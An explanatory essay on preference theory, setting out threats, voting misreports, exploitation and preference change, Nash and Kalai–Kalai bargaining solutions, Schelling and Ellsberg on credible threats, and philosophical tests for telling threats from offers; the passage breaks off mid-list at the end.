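# Threats, manipulation and exploitation in the theory of preferences, and AI systems that shape what people want

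## Preferences, and four ways to take advantage of them

In economics and decision theory, a preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. The agent may be a person, a firm or a government. Economists use these rankings to explain what people buy and how they bargain. Social choice theorists, who study voting and other ways groups make decisions, ask how to combine many people's rankings into one decision. Both usually take the rankings as given and ask how best to satisfy them.

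Anyone who knows an agent's preferences may be able to take advantage of it. They can threaten it, lie to a procedure it relies on, profit from contradictions or cravings in what it wants, or change what it wants. Theorists have mostly studied these practices separately, in work on bargaining, voting, consumer behaviour and the ethics of persuasion. All four are relevant to AI systems, which learn from people's judgements and now talk to much of the public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, and that content can shape their opinions and purchases.

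### Preference relations

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of a set of outcomes, expressed as comparisons between pairs. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A to B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. The relation describes which outcomes the agent would choose over others, but not the agent's reasons.

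Theorists usually impose two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes, so either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, which rules out circular rankings.

Both conditions are open to dispute. Completeness seems reasonable for a choice between investment portfolios, but it is much less clear that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Some philosophers argue against transitivity using choices where a different feature stands out in each pair. A buyer choosing among three cars might compare the first and second by speed, the second and third by safety, and the third and first by looks, and end up with circular preferences. The best-known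 defence of transitivity is that a trader can lead anyone with circular preferences through a series of swaps, each acceptable to them, that leaves them poorer.

One way to find out an agent's preferences is to watch what it chooses. A preference inferred from a choice is called a revealed preference. If someone takes an apple when they could have had a banana, an economist records that they prefer the apple. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preferences by choices, with no reference to the mind. On that definition preferences are automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most economists did not fully adopt his view, and many philosophers hold that a preference is a judgement that explains the choice.

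The difference matters when choices look inconsistent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a visitor to a friend's house stays for tea rather than go home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. Judging by the choices alone, the visitor first preferred tea to going home and then going home to tea, although the cocaine was never a serious option. The obvious explanation is that the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer, which a record of the choices doesn't include.

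### Utility and its missing zero

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure it accurately, and argued that social scientists should settle for comparisons. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* notes that people will laugh if you ask how many units of happiness a banana would give them, but they can tell you whether they would rather have an apple.

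A utility function, in the modern sense, represents a preference relation by assigning numbers to outcomes, so that A gets a higher number than B exactly when the agent strictly prefers A to B. If there are finitely many outcomes and the relation is complete and transitive, such numbers always exist. They represent only the order of the outcomes, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well, so it makes no sense to average them. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so an even gamble on the first pair looks better. But if 5 is the highest utility of any outcome, raising it to 10 keeps the order the same and raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

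Theorists use lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard version of this method in 1944, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

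The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new numbers are the old ones multiplied by four, plus one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet completeness, transitivity and a few further conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, changes each lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, because its probabilities add up to one. The order of the lotteries therefore stays the same. Denti (2015) proves the converse in *Expected Utility*, showing that any two utility functions that represent the same preferences through expected utility differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

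The unit and the zero point of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are therefore conventions, as they are for everyday temperature. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this by comparing temperature with length. An arm four times as long as a pencil is four times as long whether measured in inches or in light years. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of utilities likewise depend on the choice of scale.

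It is easy to reintroduce a fixed zero without noticing. The forum post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives an example. Someone gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, and so prefers a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, to certain vanilla. Add 4 to both numbers and the preference seems to flip, because half of 12 is 6 and vanilla is now worth 7. The mistake is leaving the utility of getting no ice cream at 0, when it must also rise by 4. The gamble is then worth 8, which is still more than vanilla.

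This matters for the study of threats. Suppose a shopkeeper would most like to keep both his money and his window, would next prefer to pay a gangster and keep the window, and would least like to keep the money and lose the window. If utilities of 10, 8 and 0 represent his preferences, so do 0, −2 and −10. Paying looks like a smaller benefit on the first scale and a loss on the second, though his preferences are the same. Andrew Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the standard axioms provide no canonical way to identify an agent's zero-utility outcome. Bargaining theorists have to add one, called the disagreement point, which is the set of payoffs the parties get if bargaining fails.

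Utilities also cannot be compared across people. Two travellers may rank all options and lotteries the same way, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option. Without further assumptions, nobody can say whether the gangster's gain is larger than the shopkeeper's loss.

### From one agent to several

Economists often use a more modest standard that avoids comparing one person's gains with another's losses. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. This standard requires only each person's own ranking of the options, but it rules out a change that helps almost everybody a great deal if even one person loses slightly.

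Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement also depends on the starting point. Suppose smashing the window would be some trouble for the gangster. Payment is then a Pareto improvement over a smashed window, since both men prefer it, but not over the situation the day before the gangster walked in.

When each person's outcome depends on what others do, theorists describe the situation as a game, with a set of players, the actions open to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. Games often have many equilibria. Critch cites the "folk theorems", which show that repeated dealings, or the ability to talk and make commitments, can produce a very large range of them. Even if we know everyone's preferences, we may therefore be able to predict little about what will happen,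 and a player who can steer the others towards a favourable equilibrium can gain a lot.

A social choice function is a rule that picks an outcome for every possible list of the participants' rankings. Majority vote between two candidates is the simplest example. In practice, the people applying the rule rely on the rankings participants report, and they cannot check whether those reports are truthful.

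### The four practices

**Threats.** The gangster tells the shopkeeper to pay or have his window broken. Before the visit, the shopkeeper could keep both his money and his window, and now he cannot. The gangster has changed the consequences of the shopkeeper's options, but a theorist modeling the threat holds the shopkeeper's preferences fixed. The threat works because the shopkeeper dislikes a broken window more than he dislikes paying, and it would not work on someone who did not care about windows.

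**Misreporting.** Nine colleagues vote on where to have lunch, and the place with the most votes wins. Four want curry, three want pizza and two want noodles. The noodle-lovers, who prefer pizza to curry, say pizza is their favourite, so pizza beats curry by five votes to four. Only their report has changed, since the theorist holds the restaurants, the voting rule and everyone's true preferences fixed. The four curry-lovers lose out, though nobody has threatened them or tried to change their minds.

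**Exploitation of inconsistent or addictive preferences.** Many people would take one apple today over two apples tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one apple in 50. Suppose such a person holds a voucher for one apple on day 50. For a small fee, a trader swaps it for a voucher for two apples on day 51. On day 50, the customer prefers one apple now to two tomorrow, so the trader swaps the voucher for one apple, for another small fee. The customer ends up with the apple they were originally due, but has paid two fees. The trader has only added options, and the customer welcomed each of them at the time. The model treats the customer's preferences, including their inconsistency, as fixed.

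Addiction gives a seller a similar opportunity. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes will still pay for the next packet. Philosophers call his wish a second-order preference, or meta-preference, because it is a preference about which preferences to have.

**Changing the preferences.** Advertising is the usual example. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained of "the manipulation of consumer desire", and likened its target to a man beset by demons that made him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The advertiser changes the customer's ranking, while the goods on sale and their prices may stay the same. This is awkward for a theory that takes preferences as given. A customer who would once have kept her two pounds and drunk tap water might buy bottled water after a campaign. The purchase leaves her worse off by her old ranking but better off by her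 new one, and the two rankings alone don't settle which should count.

Some economists have doubted that the fourth practice exists separately. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in prices, incomes and information can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, even if preferences stay the same. They persuaded much of the profession to stop discussing preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences includes several observations that count against their view. Appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones. Most people remember wanting different things as children. The idea of restraining oneself, or of refining one's taste, makes little sense if tastes never change.

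Stigler and Becker were right about some cases, though. A person who learns that fluoride prevents tooth decay will start to prefer fluoride toothpaste, but her underlying wish for healthy teeth stays the same. A preference shift, meaning any change in what a person wants, can thus come from a new belief, and a good dentist causes many of them. We also shouldn't assume that advertisers have much power over what people want. The philosopher Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its influence on consumers.

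### Two meanings of "manipulation"

Social choice theorists use the word "manipulation" for what the noodle-lovers did. They call a procedure strategyproof, or non-manipulable, if no participant can gain by stating false preferences. Ethicists and AI researchers use the word for influence on a person's choices or preferences that is covert or bypasses their judgement. Someone can do either without doing the other. From here on, "misreporting" means the first and "manipulation" means only the second.

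Manipulation is easier to understand when compared with coercion, rational persuasion and exploitation. Coercion uses threats to change someone's options. The philosopher Joseph Raz contrasted it with manipulation, which leaves the options unchanged but perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that the person can endorse the new belief as their own. Exploitation means profiting from a weakness in someone's preferences, beliefs or situation at their expense, and it requires no deceit. The apple trader, for example, can explain exactly how he makes his money and still collect fees from anyone who cannot resist.

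These distinctions are hard to draw in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and force important and difficult, and *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) says the field still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

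The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys rival definitions, most of which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each covers some clear cases and misses others. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits misdirection well but leaves out a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. A broader definition that covers every non-rational influence would include the nagging, but also a graphic warning on a cigarette packet and a candidate dressing up for an interview. Ethicists also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by choosing whichever of two true statements leads to the decision she favours. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if she mentions a 90% survival rate than if she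 mentions a 10% death rate, and she has to start with one of them.

Defining manipulation as influence that is covert or bypasses judgement excludes some open pressure that people ordinarily call manipulative. Some of that pressure counts as a threat anyway. For example, a man who tells his friend that he will sulk and end the friendship unless he gets his way has announced a penalty for refusal, much as the gangster did.

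## How threats pay in bargaining theory

Suppose Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about how much money they end up with. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online article about how to prevent threats, gives this example and has Alice demand $1,000 for not pressing the button. Bargaining theory can be used to calculate how much she could get. In its best-known version, by the mathematician John Nash, Bob pays her $4,750 and she never presses the button.

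### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, such as a buyer and a seller who would both accept any of several prices. He wanted to know how much each should expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally good at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences. The payoffs they get if they fail to agree are called the disagreement point.

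Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If their disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, they choose the utilities u₁ and u₂ that maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), with neither person receiving less than their disagreement payoff.

He derived this rule from a few axioms about how reasonable bargainers would behave. They never settle on one outcome if another would be better for both. If the set of possible outcomes looks the same from either side, they gain equally. If they would choose an outcome from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller part of that set that includes it. And since the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, changing them does not affect what the bargainers choose.

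The proof uses units in which the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first outcome would give a product above 1. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the bargainers would have to choose a gain of 1 each. Removing the parts that aren't available leaves their choice unchanged.

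The calculation is simpler if the two can pay each other and value each extra dollar equally. If T is the most they can have between them, their gains add up to a surplus of T − d₁ − d₂. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each person gets their disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. For the first person, that is (T + d₁ − d₂)/2. If the second person's disagreement payoff falls by a dollar, the first person's share rises by fifty cents.

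Nobody could take advantage of this in Nash's 1950 model, which excludes cases like Alice's button by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without their consent.

### Choosing what to threaten

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended bargaining theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Nash wrote an earlier version under the same title in 1950 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That version derived the solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

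Theorists call the result variable-threat bargaining. As Kalai and Kalai (2011) describe it in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, each player first chooses a threat, which is the action they will take if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then split the surplus from that point according to Nash's 1950 solution. Because they know this in advance, each chooses the threat that leads to the best settlement for them, given the other's threat. Nash showed that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of this game.

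In the button example, only Alice has a choice to make. If she makes no threat, the disagreement point is (10,000, 10,000). They already have all the money, so there is no surplus and neither has a reason to pay the other. If she threatens to press the button, the disagreement point is (9,500, 0). Together they would have $9,500 without an agreement and $20,000 with one, so the surplus is $10,500. Each gets half of it, so Bob pays Alice $4,750 not to press the button, which leaves her with $14,750 and him with $5,250.

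Alice's settlement depends on her disagreement payoff minus Bob's, so a threat is worth making whenever carrying it out would hurt him more than her. Even if pressing the button cost Alice $9,000, the threat would earn her $500.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also considers a case where Bob has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If both players threaten to press their buttons, failed negotiations would leave Alice with $7,500 and Bob $1,000 in debt. The surplus is now $13,500, and the settlement is $14,250 for Alice and $5,750 for Bob. Having the button saves Bob $500, although pressing it would leave him worse off.

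In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics question the equal division of the surplus. They object that standard theory lets power determine what players get after a breakdown but ignores it when they share the gains from avoiding one. In their example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of €10. If they went to court, €7 would go on costs, the sibling with the better lawyer would get €2, and the other would get €1. Nash's solution splits the €7 saved equally, so the siblings end up with €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would first agree to take their €2 and €1, then face a similar dispute over the remaining €7, in which the stronger one again does twice as well. Repeating this step leads to a split of about €6.67 to €3.33. If this argument is right, Nash's solution can understate what a strong party gains.

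### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same settlement by a different calculation. They separate a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are directly opposed. For each outcome, the shared part gives both players the average of their two payoffs, and the competitive part contains whatever is left over. Alice's two options look like this:

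| Alice's action | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Shared part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10,000, 10,000 | 10,000, 10,000 | 0, 0 |
| Presses the button | 9,500, 0 | 4,750, 4,750 | 4,750, −4,750 |

In the shared part, the players can get at most $10,000 each. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The value of such a game is the amount a player can guarantee however well the opponent plays, and Alice can guarantee $4,750 by pressing. Adding the two parts gives $14,750 for Alice and $5,250 for Bob. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco" value. A player's coco value is half the largest joint payoff, plus half the value to that player of the zero-sum game in which each player tries to maximise the difference between their own payoff and the other's.

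The $20,000 comes from Alice leaving the button alone, but Bob pays her an extra $4,750 because she could press it.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, also prove that the coco value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. When both players are fully informed, the list is as follows:

- The players' values add up to the largest total they can achieve.
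- Adding a fixed sum to one player's payoff in every outcome adds the same sum to that player's value.
- Gaining an extra action never lowers a player's value.
- A player who does better than the other in every possible outcome gets at least as much as the other.
- Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.

We can follow their proof with Alice and Bob. First, we give Bob an extra option that leaves Alice with $14,750 and him with $5,250, whatever she does. The largest total is still $20,000, and the new option can't lower Bob's value, so it can't raise Alice's. Next, we take away Alice's option of leaving the button alone, which can't raise her value either. Alice now finishes exactly $9,500 ahead of Bob whichever option he takes, so by the second and fourth conditions, her value must be at least $9,500 more than his. The two values add up to $20,000,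 so hers is at least $14,750. Neither change raised her value, so it must also be at least $14,750 in the original game. By a similar argument, Bob gets at least $5,250.

Anyone who thinks Alice should get nothing for her threat must therefore reject at least one of these conditions, and the one about extra actions is a natural candidate. Kalai and Kalai defend it in a short paper, arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this maximises the total they can achieve. That justifies rewarding someone who finds a more efficient way to do a job, but it hardly justifies rewarding Alice, whose button can only reduce the total. *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts on an AI alignment research forum, introduces the coco value and looks for improvements on it. One later proposal, the ROSE value, is designed to resist threats.

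A threat in this theory need not be hostile. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 in total if the second seller went to the airport, so the first pays the second $160 to go there, leaving them with $440 and $240. Each seller's "threat" is to go to the beach, which they would have done anyway, whereas Alice would not press her button if she had nobody to threaten.

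### Making a threat believable

Suppose Bob refuses to pay. Alice can either spend $500 to destroy his money, which gains her nothing, or keep the $500. If she cares only about money, she will keep it. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he refuses, and the threat earns her nothing.

Nash's result therefore depends on Alice being able to bind herself before Bob decides. In a passage that Kalai and Kalai quote, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten say that a situation, by definition, allows variable threats only if each player can choose a way to retaliate and commit to using it. Nash also assumed that the players could enforce any agreement they reached. Without enforcement, Bob might pay and lose his money anyway.

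In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how people commit themselves in practice and wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller has to accept his offer or lose the sale.

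Alice could similarly bet a friend $1,000 that she will press the button if Bob refuses. After a refusal, pressing would cost her $500 and not pressing would cost her $1,000. Schelling points out that the other side can undermine such an arrangement by approaching the third party. Alice's friend expects to win nothing, since Alice will press, and so might release her from the bet for a small fee from Bob. This kind of commitment works best when the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

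Schelling describes other ways to make a threat credible. A person can stake their reputation on following through, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. They can pretend to be vengeful, or to underestimate how much carrying out the threat would hurt them. They can also put themselves in a position where only the other side can prevent the damage, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop.

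Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the same problem in 1959. His *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) presents it as a game in which the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept resistance or punish it. A threat is usually implausible because carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it more plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by not carrying out the threat, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He cites Hitler as someone who appeared irrational because he was irrational.

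In Ellsberg's account, a threat can work even if the victim is far from certain that it would be carried out. If Bob cares only about his average payoff, he should pay $4,750 whenever he thinks the chance that Alice would carry out her threat is above 47.5%. For the original demand of $1,000, a 10% chance is enough. Alice may therefore do well to ask for less if she can't fully convince him. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art, because the payoffs and risks are matters of subjective judgement.

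Schelling's analysis also casts doubt on the figure of $4,750. Nash's players can commit to a threat but not to a take-it-or-leave-it price. Schelling argues that if people could make any promise binding, the first person to make a firm offer would win. Alice could commit to pressing the button unless Bob hands over $9,999, and he would be a dollar better off paying. If Bob moved first, he could commit to paying nothing, and Alice would have no reason to make a threat. Schelling also thinks a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, such as a threat to smash an old car with a new one. That threat would earn nothing in Nash's game.

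People can also commit at the same time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter. An offer binds its sender once signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, and they can end up bound to incompatible positions. For the same reason, a stubborn victim is safe only if the threatener learns of the stubbornness before committing to the threat. Schelling notes that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a messenger arrives with a threat that its sender can no longer withdraw. Nash's players always reach an agreement, so his model leaves out this kind of disaster.

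Better information doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly, and finds no obvious way to decide between two outcomes. If the victim is certain to refuse, the threatener will foresee this and make no threat. If the threatener is instead certain to follow through, the victim will foresee that and give in.

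### Bargaining without binding threats

Economists have also studied what happens if the players in Nash's variable-threat game cannot commit to their threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the negotiation as a series of alternating offers, with a risk that talks break down before the players agree. They analysed one version with commitment and one without, and the results of both differed from the standard ones. They could recover the standard results only by adding further assumptions, and concluded that the earlier theory had tacitly relied on them. So even when threats are binding, Nash's answer depends on how the bargaining proceeds.

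In a related family of models, the players carry on their dispute while they negotiate. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) studies a model in which one player makes an offer and, if the other rejects it, both choose how to act for one period before the next offer. Earlier models of this type dealt with unions, which could strike or keep working during contract talks. Workers lose their wages while they strike, but they may still prefer to strike if they expect management to offer worse terms once they back down, and this expectation can take the place of a binding commitment.

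This makes some threats credible, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict. There is always an equilibrium in which the players act between offers as they would if there were nothing to negotiate, so neither hurts themselves to pressure the other. There are usually many other equilibria, including some with long delays and some in which the players never agree, even though both fully know each other's payoffs. Alice's threat to press the button is harder to make credible than a threat to strike, because she can destroy Bob's money only once. If he refuses and she will never deal with him or anyone else again, she has no later negotiation to influence by pressing it.

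### Threats to leave

In Nash's theory, a better disagreement payoff always helps when there is money to divide, but this seems wrong for some threats. Suppose two partners can earn $100 together, and one of them has a job offer worth $30. If we treat the job as her disagreement payoff, she gets $30 plus half of the remaining $70, or $65. But if they would have split the money equally without the job offer, her partner can point out that leaving would mean giving up $50 for $30. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in 1989, with experimental support, that an outside option like this matters only if it is worth more than the person would get from the partnership without it. With an offer of $60, she would get $60 of the $100.

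Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extend this idea to groups. They distinguish the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if no group forms, from what a smaller group, or coalition, could get by acting alone. Their solution still maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, but it first rules out any division that a coalition could reject in favour of something better for all its members. The coalition's threat limits the possible divisions, but the solution does not deduct it from the members' payoffs before sharing the rest.

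Suppose three people can earn $120 together and would get nothing if no group formed, so an equal split gives them $40 each. If two of them could leave with $70 to share as they liked, the equal split would stand, since it already gives them $80 between them. If they could leave with $90, they would do better by leaving than by accepting the equal split, so the solution becomes $45 for each of them and $30 for the third person.

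Ray and Vohra derive this from axioms close to Nash's, plus a new one about scaling. Suppose the group would choose the first of two divisions, neither of which any coalition would reject. The new axiom requires that there is some way to scale up everyone's payoffs in both divisions, while the coalitions' options stay the same, so that the group still chooses the first. In Nash's original setting this follows because units of utility are arbitrary. With coalitions it is a separate assumption, and it stops their threats from counting as deductions.

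Under this approach, Alice would gain nothing from her button if we treated it as an outside option. On her own, she can get at most the $10,000 she already has, and pressing would leave her with less. But Ray and Vohra use "threat" to mean only what a group could secure for itself, and they make no assumption about harm to those left behind. Their theory takes the disagreement point as given. If Alice has already committed to pressing, and that commitment sets the disagreement point at (9,500, 0), the product formula still gives her $14,750.

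### What makes extortion different from trade

On Nash's account, then, a believable threat is a form of bargaining power that earns money in the same way as a good alternative job or a scarce skill. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise describes extortion as having the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Suppose there is no button, Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, and they could earn another $10,500 by starting a business together. The disagreement point and the total are the same as before, so Nash's solution again gives Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250. But Bob is now $5,250 richer for having met Alice, whereas in the original example he is $4,750 poorer.

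According to the article, threats and trades differ in practice in their effects before and after the deal. Someone who gives in to a threat encourages others to threaten them, while someone who makes a good trade encourages others to trade. People also have reason to prepare against threats. On Nash's figures, Alice would pay up to $4,750 to acquire the button, and Bob would pay up to $4,750 to stop her. They could waste a lot of money this way before the game begins, even though Alice never presses the button and the $20,000 in the model remains intact.

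The axioms also give Bob no grounds for complaint. Kalai and Kalai intend the coco value partly as a guide for arbitrators, and describe its axioms as principles of efficiency, fairness and stability. An arbitrator who followed it would tell Bob to pay Alice $4,750 for not destroying his money. Most people would think that unfair because the money was Bob's to begin with, but the disagreement point is only what he would have if the talks failed. To say that Alice has wronged him, we need another baseline, such as what he had before she made the threat or, as Critch proposes, a boundary around what is his.

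## Telling a threat from an offer

A tenant goes upstairs to complain about loud music. The neighbour says he loves his music loud but will turn it down for $10. In the building next door, another tenant makes the same complaint to a man who plays music only so that people will pay him to stop, and he also charges $10. Each tenant can pay for quiet or put up with the noise, but most people would call only the second man an extortionist.

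Call the two neighbours the music lover and the racketeer, and suppose quiet is worth $30 to either tenant. A table of what the tenants get by paying or refusing looks the same in both buildings. The difference appears only if we add a column for what the neighbour would have done if he had seen no chance of payment:

| | Tenant pays | Tenant refuses | No chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | Quiet, minus $10 | Noise | Noise |
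| Racketeer | Quiet, minus $10 | Noise | Quiet |

Nash's theory does not use the last column. Suppose the music is worth $4 to the music lover and costs the racketeer $1 in annoyance. Under Nash's solution, the music lover is then paid $17 and the racketeer $14.50, provided the racketeer can commit to keep playing if he isn't paid. The racketeer gets less because he likes the noise less, and his motive makes no other difference.

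The wording of a proposal also doesn't show whether it is a threat or an offer, since both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure.

### What would normally happen

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the most influential test in 1969. On his account, slightly simplified, one person coerces another if he tries to stop her from doing something by credibly telling her that he will make it less attractive than the alternative, and she holds back partly for that reason. Both neighbours meet these conditions if the tenant pays, since each has made keeping the $10 less attractive than handing it over. Because the conditions fit offers as well as threats, Nozick separated the two with a baseline, which he described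 as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

To apply the test, we compare the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber tells a passer-by he will hurt her if she keeps her purse. Normally she could keep it unharmed, so he is threatening her. A travel agent tells a customer he won't provide a holiday unless she pays. Normally she wouldn't get a free holiday, so he is making an offer.

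If "normal" just means what we would predict, the racketeer can turn his threat into an offer by carrying it out often enough. On the first evening, the tenant could have expected quiet, so the demand for $10 correctly counts as a threat. After the racketeer has played every night for a month, noise is what normally happens, so the same demand counts as an offer.

Nozick illustrated the problem with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an improvement on what usually happens, but the owner is clearly threatening the slave.

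The predictive baseline also wrongly counts some offers as threats. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), summarises the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a poorer offer.

### What ought to happen

"Normal" can also mean what morality requires. The slave ought not to be beaten at all, so on this baseline the owner's proposal is a threat. In Alan Wertheimer's theory, the best known of this type, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would leave a recipient who refuses worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. The threat is coercive only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Few people would say that one noisy evening leaves the tenant with no reasonable choice, so the racketeer may be threatening her without coercing her.

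The moral baseline has trouble telling the two neighbours apart. Both men are making threats if tenants have a right to quiet, and neither is if people may play what they like in their own homes. To get the usual verdict, that only one of them is making a threat, we need a more specific rule, such as one against making noise in order to charge for stopping. But that rule assumes the distinction we wanted the test to draw.

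Nozick suggested that when the predictive and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. This gives the right answer for the slave, but it also makes the music lover a threatener in a building where tenants have a right to quiet. Michael Gorr went further and argued that the recipient's preferences should decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would like free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company coerces its customers when it says it will cut off those who don't pay. Gorr accepted at least one result of this kind. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, he would call it coercive if Smith offered, for a fee, to change television habits that Jones disapproves of, which is very close to the music lover's case.

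David Zimmerman suggested a different baseline, the situation the recipient would face if the proposer were not specially interfering. He imagined an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. Zimmerman considered the job offer coercive if the employer had also stopped anyone from building a boat. To apply this test to the neighbours, we must decide whether playing music in one's own flat is special interference, which is again a question about what people are permitted to do.

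Some philosophers object that using any moral baseline to define threats is circular, as Kiener reports in *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a racketeer's proposal counts as a threat because it is wrong, we can't then explain why it is wrong by calling it a threat. These critics add that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is using coercion, even if he has every right to. But Kiener notes that they often admit they need some value judgement to explain when coercion excuses a victim or invalidates her consent.

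### The default and the policy test

We can also try to define extortion with a game tree. The proposer either leaves things as they are, which is the default, or makes a threat. The target gives in or resists, and if he resists, the proposer decides whether to carry out the threat. The situation counts as extortion if the players' preferences meet these conditions:

- The proposer's best outcome is for the target to give in.
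- Giving in leaves the target worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the proposer worse off than either backing down or the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

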